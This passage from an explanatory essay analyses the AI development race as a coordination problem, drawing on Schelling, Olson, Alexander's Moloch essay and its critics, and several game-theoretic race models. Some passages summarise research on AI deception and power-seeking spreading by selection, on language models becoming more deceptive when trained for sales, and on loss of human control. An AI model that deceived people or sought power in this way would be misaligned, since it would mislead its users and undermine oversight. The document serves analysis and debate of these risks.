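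Schelling defines *k* as the smallest number of people who can make themselves better off by cooperating than if nobody had cooperated, even if nobody else joins them. On the graph, *k* is where the lower line rises to the upper line's starting height.

In a hypothetical group of ten companies, each can give up 5 points to be careful. Each careful company gives every company, including itself, 2 points.

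| Careful companies | Each careful company gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Here *k* is 3, because two careful companies lose a point each but three gain a point each. The other seven then gain 6 each without being careful. If one of the three dropped out, it would get 4 if the other two carried on, but 0 if they gave up in response, which is worse than the 1 it gets by staying in. The coalition can therefore hold if its members can make their care depend on each other's, much as in Olson's intermediate group.

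Once three companies have committed, three of the others would gain by forming their own coalition, and then three more would, leaving one outsider. Starting with a larger coalition can produce a worse result. If eight companies joined at once, the remaining two would get 16 points each and would have no reason to join, because each company would get only 15 if all ten joined.

The size of *k* sometimes depends on how many people stay out. In Schelling's lighthouse example it doesn't, because a few shipowners can split the cost of a lighthouse and gain from it no matter how many others use its light. But in his whaling example, if enough whalers hunt without limit, the rest can't gain by holding back, however many of them do, because the others catch the whales they spare.

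### Where Schelling parts from Hardin

Hardin's solution to the tragedy of the commons was coercion that a majority had agreed to. Schelling separates situations that need continuing enforcement from those in which people will keep to the better outcome once they reach it. When the two lines on his graph cross, as in the case of ridicule, everyone may be waiting for the others to move. Talking to each other may be enough to reach the better outcome, or a large enough group may need to switch together. If the choice is new, it may be enough for everyone to expect the others to choose well.

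A rule can also change what people want. Schelling points out that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing one that the league requires. A company could find it easier to explain a delay to its investors if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

In some cases Schelling was no more hopeful than Hardin. He describes a commons made up of two pastures. A herdsman who moves his cattle off the crowded one helps everyone who stays but may do worse himself. No group would gain by moving unless those who stayed compensated it, so even a willing coalition may need a way to share the proceeds or take turns.

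Hardin had opened with the nuclear arms race and then dropped it. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin had already treated it at length in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), where they looked for ways enemies could cooperate while remaining enemies. Such cooperation could make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. It is possible because, according to *The Future of Arms Control*, even in war one side does not always gain what the other loses. On this view, arms control need not mean fewer weapons. Two governments that each made their missiles harder to destroy in a surprise attack might keep just as many, but would have less reason to fire first in a crisis.

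In his 1973 paper, Schelling considers people or countries that want to be armed if others are, but would rather not be if others aren't. If the weapons are hidden, nobody can tell which situation they are in. He suggests that reliable checks could help even where nobody can ban the weapons. AI companies could likewise keep competing for customers under an agreement about testing or pace, but they would need to be able to check compliance. That will be difficult if training runs are as easy to hide as Anthropic says.

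### A handful of large developers and many small ones

Five or six frontier developers, who together set the pace of AI development, probably form what Olson called an intermediate group. A developer that slowed down alone would bear the whole loss and gain little extra time, because the others would carry on. But there are few enough of them that each would notice if another abandoned a joint slowdown. Anthropic's conditional willingness to slow down is what one would expect from a member of such a group. Under Olson's theory, the group may or may not reach an agreement.

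For safety research, the same companies may be closer to a privileged group. A method that makes a company's own models more reliable can be worth developing even if that company pays the full cost, and the company may then publish it for everyone. In that case, Olson's theory predicts that the largest developers will do most of the research, smaller ones will use it without paying, and there will still be too little of it.

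Whether three of the six companies could usefully slow down without the rest depends on whether their situation is more like the lighthouse or the whale hunt. If it is like the lighthouse, each careful company removes some of the danger, and *k* could be well below six. If it is like the whale hunt, outsiders do what the coalition has left undone, and a partial slowdown mostly changes who gets there first. Scarce chips would slow the outsiders down, and a company six months behind, as David Bellamy says his institute is, would need time to catch up even if the leaders stopped completely. A coalition of the leaders might therefore gain some months, but nobody has measured *k*, and it would probably rise as the outsiders caught up.

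The many small developers are more like a latent group. Each can reasonably think its own restraint would make no difference, while benefiting from the safety research that the large companies fund and the public trust they earn. The large companies can tolerate this free riding as long as a small developer can do only a little damage. If a small developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, the large companies' care would not make up for its carelessness in the way that the large property owner's payment made up for the others' failure to pay. Olson's remedy would be a selective incentive. For instance, cloud providers might rent large numbers of chips only to developers that follow an agreed safety rule, though the providers would need their own reason to turn customers away.

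## The 2014 Moloch essay and its use in AI risk writing

Olson and Schelling each worked out when a group will fail to do what all its members want. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander gathered many such failures under the name Moloch, which writers on AI risk have used ever since. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, a god to whom parents once sacrificed their children, stands for modern civilisation at its worst. Alexander argues that a system can persist even when everybody in it hates it and nobody is keeping it going, because each person is responding to incentives that the others' behaviour creates.

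### Competing for one thing at the expense of another

In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, several parties compete for something, such as profit, votes or territory, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the others fall behind until they do the same or drop out. Once everyone left has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage any more and the thing they gave up is gone. The process starts again when another such opportunity appears.

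One of the essay's examples is a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more. If he did, his shirts would cost more than his rivals' and he would go bankrupt. His rivals might also want to pay more, but none of them can risk it without a guarantee that the others won't undercut them. Similarly, a frontier AI developer might give up three months of testing to have the most capable model.

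Hardin's herdsmen ruin the pasture because each wants more cattle. In Alexander's trap, what most people want hardly matters, because competition removes anyone who holds back. His argument therefore holds only if sacrificing other values brings a real competitive advantage and those who refuse lose enough to be replaced. His critics mostly dispute the second condition.

### A thousand fish farms

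A thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from one farm lowers every farm's income by $1, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700.

Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own pollution and earns $999, while everyone else's income falls to $699. The others notice and start to copy him.

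| Farms without a filter | Each of them earns | Each farm with a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

By the time 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve is earning less than he did when everyone used one, so he proposes a pact. Everyone signs except one farmer, Mike, who now earns $999, and the pact fails as the others switch off their filters again. Alexander concludes that a self-interested farmer may want a pact, but will often prefer to stay out of it while the others sign.

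In Schelling's terms, *k* is 301, the smallest number of farms that could run filters and be better off than if none did, even if all the rest polluted. It is hard to get 301 competitors to make their behaviour depend on one another's, though a few who dealt with each other every month might manage it.

### Four restraints and a Gardener

Alexander gives four reasons why the world isn't already much worse, and argues that technology will weaken all of them.

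The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the seabed, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat and don't need to compete until their numbers catch up. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty. It would end quickly if people could create new workers by copying software.

Physical limits also restrain exploitation. A slave owner who denied his slaves food and sleep would get less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable past a certain point. This limit doesn't apply to robots, which need neither food nor sleep.

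Competitors often win by giving people what they want, which Alexander calls utility maximisation. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please American coffee drinkers and attract Ethiopian workers. But it could sacrifice the drinkers' health by using a toxic pesticide they don't know about, and a coffee-picking robot could replace the workers.

The last restraint is coordination, which to Alexander means an agreement plus some way to enforce it. A government can provide both, and so can students who shun classmates for cheating. Technology makes it easier to organise, but it also brings better propaganda and markets that authorities can't trace. If an AI had more power than everybody else combined, coordinating against it would be useless.

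Scott Alexander doesn't think a community can escape by walling itself off, because outsiders would still compete with it. His remedy is "a Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every rival. He thinks an AI that can improve itself could get so far ahead that nobody would catch up. He admits that giving anyone this much control risks tyranny.

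The prospect of a Gardener could make an AI race worse. If the first AI to pull ahead decides everything that follows, coming first is worth almost any sacrifice. Developers who believe this, and who distrust each other's values, have a stronger reason to hurry than companies that only want customers. In the payoff table for two companies, the reward for being fast against a careful rival would be far higher than 5.

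### Three kinds of problem under one name

Alexander's examples have different causes, so they also need different remedies.

| Kind of problem | Alexander's examples | Why people or animals give way | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | Fish farms | Each bears a tiny share of the damage it does | A limit or a charge on each user |
| Arms race | Military budgets; second jobs taken to outbid other families for houses near good schools | What counts is being ahead of the others | Equal cuts that all sides can check |
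| Selection | Rats on a crowded island; farmers displacing foragers; cancer | Those that multiply faster replace the rest | Changing which ones survive |

The example in the third row does not require anyone to choose anything. Alexander imagines rats that reach an empty island and spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more offspring, and eventually there are no artists left. An agreement among the artists would not save them unless it also bound the other rats.

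Alexander treats four further examples separately: education, science, corporate welfare and the American Congress. In these cases, a bad arrangement survives because no one can change it alone, but competition does not keep making it worse.

The AI race partly fits all three kinds. Developers may be using up a shared margin of safety, which is a commons problem, while trying to stay ahead of each other, which is an arms race. Investors may also move their money to the fastest company until the careful ones shrink, which is selection. Selection is the weakest match, since five or six companies over a few years are hardly a population. A treaty that slowed every member company equally would address the arms race among them, but selection could continue outside the treaty if new companies were free to ignore it.

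### How AI writers have used the trap

Alexander had been reading *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and took some of his darkest material from it. Bostrom considers a "multipolar" future in which many advanced AIs or digital minds compete. If anyone can copy a digital worker, wages fall until they barely cover hardware and electricity, and minds that spend time on anything except work lose out. At the extreme, the economy flourishes but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom contrasts this with a singleton, a world order with a single top-level decision-making body that can prevent any challenge to itself. A singleton could be a world government or a set of well-enforced global norms, so the idea is broader than Alexander's Gardener and doesn't require handing control to an AI.

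Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, named a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) "Moloch's Toolbox". He asks why American hospitals kept feeding some sick babies an intravenous formula that damaged their livers when a better one existed. He considers three possible causes: the people who decide may not be the ones who benefit, they may lack information that others have, or a system may be broken in several places so that no one can fix it alone. Only the last is a coordination problem like Alexander's. If customers can't tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one, independent testing might help them, but an agreement about the pace of development won't.

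In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines companies handing their management to AI systems because those that do so outpace the rest. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, people lose track of what the economy is doing, and production uses up things humans need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch adds that this could happen even if each AI did what its own company wanted. He attributes the danger to a process that would reach the same result whichever companies took part. However, obedient AIs could warn their owners and help them negotiate, so the story needs a reason why that would fail.

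In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applies the selection version of the argument to the AIs themselves. Models differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others, which is all that natural selection requires. If companies and armies prefer AIs that take over more work, deception and the pursuit of power may spread wherever they help an AI take over more. Because selection here acts on AIs, the small number of developers is not a difficulty. But developers choose which traits to keep, much as dog breeders do, so the argument depends on competition leaving them little room to choose safety.

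Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop Alexander's coffee plantation example in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people, and people who lose influence over one institution find it harder to keep influence over the others. People could lose control this way without any AI rebelling, and they may never notice that they have lost it. How far this goes depends on whether voters and owners secure their position while they still have the power to do so.

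Batu El and James Zou tested a small version of the trap in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). According to the Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?*, they borrowed the name from Alexander. They trained language models to win sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Unlike the earlier texts, their study measured how much honesty was lost to competition. But the simulation leaves out the fact that real customers often find out later that a seller lied to them.

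In 2026 the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the same trap without invoking Moloch. Bostrom and Alexander had to guess what people inside such a race would want. The signatories said they wanted a deliberate pace, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt more than a deadlock. But they gave up little by signing, and employees don't decide what their companies do.

### Contracts, norms and a little altruism

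José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, went through the essay almost line by line in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. He thinks Alexander's pessimism comes from assuming that people are completely selfish, and that it would be enough to assume they are 95% selfish.

In the essay's fish-farm example, a farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other farms a total of $999. If he values each dollar they lose at five cents of his own, their loss counts as about $50 to him, and he still switches off. He would have to value it at 30 cents or more to keep the filter on. Most people would give up 30 cents to save a friend or relative a dollar, but competing companies probably wouldn't do that for each other.

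Ricón's better solution is a contract that binds the farmers only if all thousand sign it. A farmer who refuses gets nothing, because the contract fails and everyone pollutes, while a farmer who signs gets $700. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anyone who switches off a filter.

The contract removes the temptation to free-ride but gives every farmer a veto. Ricón considers a farmer who refuses to sign unless each of the others pays him $100 a month. He would make $100,600 a month and the others $600 each, which is still more than they would make without the contract. Ricón would leave such disputes to the courts. The farmers could instead let the contract take effect once 900 have signed, so that no single farm could block it, but then each farm outside would earn $900 while those inside earned $600.

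This solution is also closer to Alexander's than Ricón suggests, since a contract backed by a court is an agreement plus enforcement. The two writers differ over who should enforce agreements. Ricón distinguishes government, which is large and hard to challenge, from governance, which can be small and specific. He would prefer a world of many overlapping rule-makers to a benevolent superintelligence, and thinks it would be somewhat easier to achieve. AI companies in one country could sign a contract that its courts enforce, but no court can reliably enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

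Ricón illustrates what norms can do with Alexander's imaginary country, where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. He argues that somebody would eventually tell their family over dinner that the rule is absurd. The family wouldn't kill them, and the idea would spread from one trusted group to the next. This is plausible because nobody gains from the shocks, so people only need to learn that the others agree. That wouldn't be enough to stop a farmer from polluting shared water, because he would still gain by polluting it even if he knew the others wanted it clean.

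Ricón also argues that true one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, and that people who deal with each other repeatedly usually learn to cooperate. Frontier developers expect to compete over many models, so they may learn to cooperate too, but this is less likely if one of them thinks the next model could end the competition.

His factual points are his strongest. The Industrial Revolution freed people from the Malthusian trap, in which population grows until it uses up every gain, and birth rates in rich countries have since fallen below two children per woman. So technology can loosen a trap as well as tighten it. He cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, but also some evidence of one in labour-market rules.

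Ricón does not solve the cases of an economy of copied minds and a badly built superintelligence. He thinks these are a different kind of problem from the fish farms, and that Alexander makes ordinary problems seem worse by grouping them with speculative ones. The current race between developers is an ordinary problem in this sense, since the people in it can still talk, sign contracts and punish each other.

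### How perfect the competition has to be

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause, also replied to Alexander in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. He observes that most communities get most people to pitch in, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most people die of something other than cancer. He thinks Alexander's readers despair because they picture something close to *perfect competition*. In such a market, many sellers offer identical goods, entry is free and information is perfect, which forces prices down to the cost of production. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he agrees that such competition would destroy every value except the one people compete on, but argues that real competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains.

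Frontier AI is far from a perfect market. There are few developers, their models differ, and entry is enormously expensive, so a company can spend something on caution without immediately going bankrupt. But competitors can be trapped without perfect competition. A prisoner's dilemma needs only two players, and two superpowers were enough for a nuclear arms race. When competition is imperfect, competitors probably won't sacrifice everything, but they may still sacrifice something they badly need.

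Some of Zvi's evidence also shows enforcement more than weak competition. One reason most cells don't become cancerous is that the immune system destroys those that start to. He concedes that past success "won't cut it" against an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can. He objects to people who talk as if that had already arrived.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a different objection in an early reply, *Moloch*. He argued that competition can't eliminate substance in politicians if they need at least some of it as well as a good appearance, though it can if a good enough appearance makes up for a lack of substance. He added that better information would restrain the coffee plantation, because journalists could easily publicise a poison in the coffee. By the same reasoning, competition should protect the kinds of AI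 safety that customers notice, such as a model not deleting their files. It would do much less to prevent a rare disaster that mainly harms people who never bought the product.

### Alexander's later views

Alexander moved closer to his critics' position in *Studies On Slack* (2020), although he didn't present it as a reply to them. He imagines animals that could evolve eyes only by acquiring three parts in turn, each of which requires 1% more food and is useless without the others. Under intense competition, an animal with one part dies out, so eyes never evolve. The species would do better if its members competed less, but no animal can choose this alone. A developer with a lead of only a few months faces a similar problem with a safety method that takes three years to develop and is useless until it is finished.

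Alexander now thinks such traps have a way out that doesn't require a Gardener. Cells in a body compete, but bodies compete too, and bodies that suppress cancer leave more descendants. Likewise, a company that rewards good work over office politics tends to beat one that doesn't. Members of a group need shared rules and punishment for breaking them, and competition between groups favours those with better rules. Without shared rules, pressure on the groups can backfire. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists killed off groups of insects that grew too numerous, hoping to breed insects that reproduced less. The insects evolved to eat each other's young instead.

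Governments could play the outer role for AI companies, since each government has laws and the power to enforce them. But no comparable authority exists above governments, and rules improve in this way only if some groups fail while others survive. If one country's careless developer could cause a disaster everywhere, no better-governed country would be left to learn from its failure.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander questions whether AI is an arms race. He argues that no country's lead in electricity, cars or computers changed the balance of power for long, and every developed country now has them. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He expects AI to be more like stealth bombers, where a country two years behind has slightly worse ones. He makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which a self-improving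 AI goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight.

In 2014 Alexander counted on that kind of speed to produce the Gardener. He later wrote that it would leave no time to correct the AI between one level and the next, so the AI's goals would be very unlikely to still match its makers' goals. If he is right, the winner would probably lose control in the case where winning matters most. He was sceptical of a fast takeoff when he wrote this, before GPT-5 was released. Anthropic has since reported that Claude writes most of the company's code, which makes the question of a fast takeoff harder to set aside. Even if AI turns out to be like electricity, with no finishing line, companies competing for customers could still wear down their shared margin of safety.

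## Formal models of the AI race: when the trap closes and when it does not

In Alexander's example, the fish farms end in ruin because he chose payoffs that make pollution profitable for each farmer. Formal models of the AI race also depend on chosen payoffs, but they state every assumption, so a reader can change one and see whether the companies still race.

### A race that teams run once

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. Whatever safety levels the losers chose, the winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

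A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. When the parameter *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and their enmity, *e*, is 1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker could win by setting its own just below 0.2, which would raise its expected payoff from 0 to nearly 0.2. The stronger team therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. The weaker team could now catch it only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The stronger team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the stronger team's safety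 level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so with an enmity of 0.3 it would take full precautions.

The formulas also give the chance of disaster for two teams before anyone knows how capable they will turn out to be.

| What the teams know | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
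| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In the middle column, a team without this information can cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 and raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But the cut adds 10 points of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, has more to gain from cutting safety.

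More teams usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first column becomes 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The result about knowledge applies to what teams know about each other's capabilities, not about each other's safety conduct. In the model, each team chooses its level of caution once and never sees its rivals test, so it can't make its caution depend on theirs. An inspector could give the parties to an agreement the information they need by confirming that a company had finished its safety tests, without revealing how close the race is.

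### Five factors on a payoff table

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask what would help companies cooperate on safety. They argue that the usual pressures for safe products are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge a complex model and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust between companies, a large shared benefit if everyone cooperates, little loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, little advantage from defecting, and a large shared harm if everyone defects.

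Each factor corresponds to one number in the two-company game. The table starts from the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, where a company always does better by being fast, and changes one number at a time.

| Factor | Change | When being careful pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The company is 90% sure its rival will be careful | Never |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 4 → 6 | Rival more than 67% likely to be careful |
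| Low advantage | Fast against a careful rival: 5 → 3 | Rival more than 67% likely to be careful |
| Low exposure | Careful against a fast rival: 0 → 3 | Rival less than 50% likely to be careful |
| Shared downside | Both fast: 2 → −1 | Rival less than 50% likely to be careful |

Trust alone doesn't stop companies from racing, but it becomes decisive once the shared benefit of being careful is larger or the advantage of racing against a careful rival is smaller. Making an all-out race worse for everyone, or reducing the loss to a careful company whose rival races, turns the game into chicken. Trust then backfires, because a company that expects its rival to be careful does better by racing. Convincing everyone that an all-out race would be a disaster might therefore leave one company racing while the others give way, unless something also reduced the winner's advantage.

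The advantage of being first may be smaller than people assume. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They restrict their analysis to cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they call the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Why small groups find it easier

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) examine why voluntary ethics guidelines for AI have so little effect. In their model, researchers belong to groups, and each can follow a guideline at a cost *c*, a share of what they have. Unless enough members of a group follow it, there is a probability *r* that everyone in the group loses a share *m*.

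One person's effort changes the outcome only when the group is exactly one cooperator short of the number needed. Following the guideline is worthwhile if the chance of being decisive, multiplied by *rm*, is greater than *c*. Suppose half the group must cooperate and each of the other members is as likely to cooperate as not. The chance of being decisive is then 37.5% in a group of four and about 18% in a group of twenty. If *rm* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.30 in the small group and 0.14 in the large one, so following the guideline is worthwhile only in the small group. It would stop being worthwhile there too if the members thought *rm* was 0.5, or if *c* rose above 0.30.

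LaCroix and Mohseni simulated 100 people who tend to copy those doing better, with some random error. They concluded that people should attempt cooperation in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and the group thinks the risk of failure is high. Cooperation depends on the risk people perceive, so a frightening accident could increase it even if the real danger stayed the same. Frontier developers are a small group, but slowing down requires a large sacrifice from them.

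The model assumes that anyone who promises to cooperate does so, which is more realistic when voluntary commitments carry penalties. If the penalty for breaking a pledge exceeds 0.2, those who signed will keep it whether or not they expect to be decisive. The penalty doesn't give anyone a reason to sign, but requiring a minimum number of signatures does, as in Ricón's fish-farm contract, because the last person needed gives up 0.2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.8. Developers whose fast work is harmless can also avoid the penalty by not signing, whereas a general fine for moving quickly would apply to them too.

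### Two states and a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant thinking) say each state would gain by breaking it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply that whether a state would gain depends on how much it thinks it would lose if the AI escaped control.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose *C*. This can happen only if the winner raced, and the model then gives it a 15% chance, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning, and raises it more when there is less uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes.

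If the two states are equally strong, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low, racing when the other does not raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under these assumptions, the formulas give three ranges.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Stable outcomes | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race | Trust |
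| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe harmony |

With twice as much uncertainty, a sprint buys less, and the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses, because it would still win 62% of the time against a racing rival and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The weaker state races, because racing is its only real chance of winning.

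The model helps explain why some researchers call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma and others call it a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt). In the model, two equally strong states are in a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is 1 and a stag hunt if *C* is 5. So people who describe the race the same way can still disagree about which game it is, because they disagree about how bad losing control would be.

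Roussel and colleagues say that, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let a catastrophe cost more than a win is worth. But this difference disappears if one rescales the payoffs so that catastrophe counts as 0 and a safe win as 1. Enmity is then

*e* = *W*/(1 + *C*)

With *W* = 1, a catastrophe that causes a loss of 9 corresponds to an enmity of *e* = 0.1. In the older model, with two teams, *µ* = 1 and known capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to about 10%. The chance is so high at *e* = 1 because a rival's success is then no better for a team than a disaster.

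The case for a moratorium has two weaknesses. First, the model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as before and no delay, so they lose nothing by pausing together. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits of superintelligence, perhaps indefinitely, which would make it less attractive to states. Second, the evidence that *C* is rising consists of open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not whether any government thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good.

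### Two companies that can change speed

The states in that model choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race with no finishing line, in which two companies can see each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time.

A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. *Racing* means always developing at top speed. *Pacing* means that tied companies move forward together at speed *g*.

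The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as bad as it is under the actual risks. The main result has two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

The first cutoff is the growth in profits that each company gives up when both slow from top speed to the speed of safety. The second is the growth a company gives up if it slows alone. If *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 20%, safety moves at half the top speed and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2 a year.

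| Effective hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Either |
| Above 0.2 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

At a hazard rate of 0.15 per year (about a 14% chance of disaster within a year), pacing is worth five years of current profits to each company, while racing is worth four. Both may still race, because a company that expects its rival to race no matter what does best by racing too. Above 0.2, a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against such a rival, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

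Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If safety moved at three-quarters of top speed, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.1, and a hazard of 0.15 would rule out permanent racing. Companies that care more about the distant future also pace more readily, provided the danger grows as they get further ahead of safety.

The outcome also depends on whether the companies are already above the safety threshold. If they are, they have to stop advancing until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.15, tied companies will do this only if the wait is about a year or less, and otherwise they race. A leader that slows down must also let its rival draw level, which is hard to accept for a company whose investors are paying for its lead.

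The model so far assumes that each company sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can see only what their rival has deployed. A company could then race in secret and build up a lead before the other responded. With a constant hazard of 0.15, pacing survives a delay of up to about three years, but at 0.11 it survives only about six months. Above the upper cutoff it survives any delay, because the danger alone deters racing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models.

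This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowing rivals' capabilities. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, and the prospect of being found out discourages them from racing. Publishing capabilities is therefore more dangerous in a short race for a final prize than in a long competition in which companies can still change speed.

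The model also assumes that there are only two companies and that no third can enter while they slow down, which makes pacing look easier than it is. But it assumes that each company counts only its own lost profits, which makes pacing look harder. A company that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace at lower levels of risk.

### Whether repetition rescues cooperation

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers will keep racing even though they deal with each other repeatedly. The working paper compares the AI race to competition between firms that turn gains in productivity into more output instead of shorter hours. According to Dasdan, the trap closes when five conditions hold:

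1. Several actors decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, which harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back.
5. Something prevents them from enforcing an agreement.

The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, which implies that everyone races. The argument about repetition rests on the fifth. Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough. Dasdan replies that this doesn't apply to AI because training runs are easy to hide and no world authority can punish cheats. That may be true, but Dasdan assumes it and doesn't work out how much secrecy would prevent cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh do, and in their model a modest delay in detection often doesn't stop pacing.

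The third condition is harder to satisfy. To show that even the winner would prefer joint restraint, Dasdan argues that an unsafe AI would probably make winning worth less than nothing. But then a developer whose rivals are holding back would do better to hold back too, so racing is no longer the better choice in every case. Dasdan allows that developers may discount the danger, which would restore the third condition, and says they would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff. That waste is a much milder tragedy than the one the paper sets out to explain.

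Dasdan also fits some familiar cases into the scheme too easily. Dasdan counts bank runs as an example, but a depositor gains from withdrawing only if others are likely to withdraw too. A bank run is therefore closer to a stag hunt, and deposit insurance works by reassuring depositors. On Dasdan's index of difficulty, advanced AI scores 3,981 and climate change scores 1,000, but these scores come from Dasdan's own ratings of each condition as low, medium, high or extreme.

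Dasdan names evidence that would refute the framework, such as a voluntary and verifiable pause of at least twelve months by the major developers. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows such a pause if the danger is great enough and safety can catch up in time.

### What the verdicts depend on

| Model | Type of game | Who bears the catastrophe | What players can observe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
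| Armstrong and colleagues | One-off race between *n* teams | Every team | No capabilities, their own, or everyone's | Enmity and knowledge of capabilities raise the danger |
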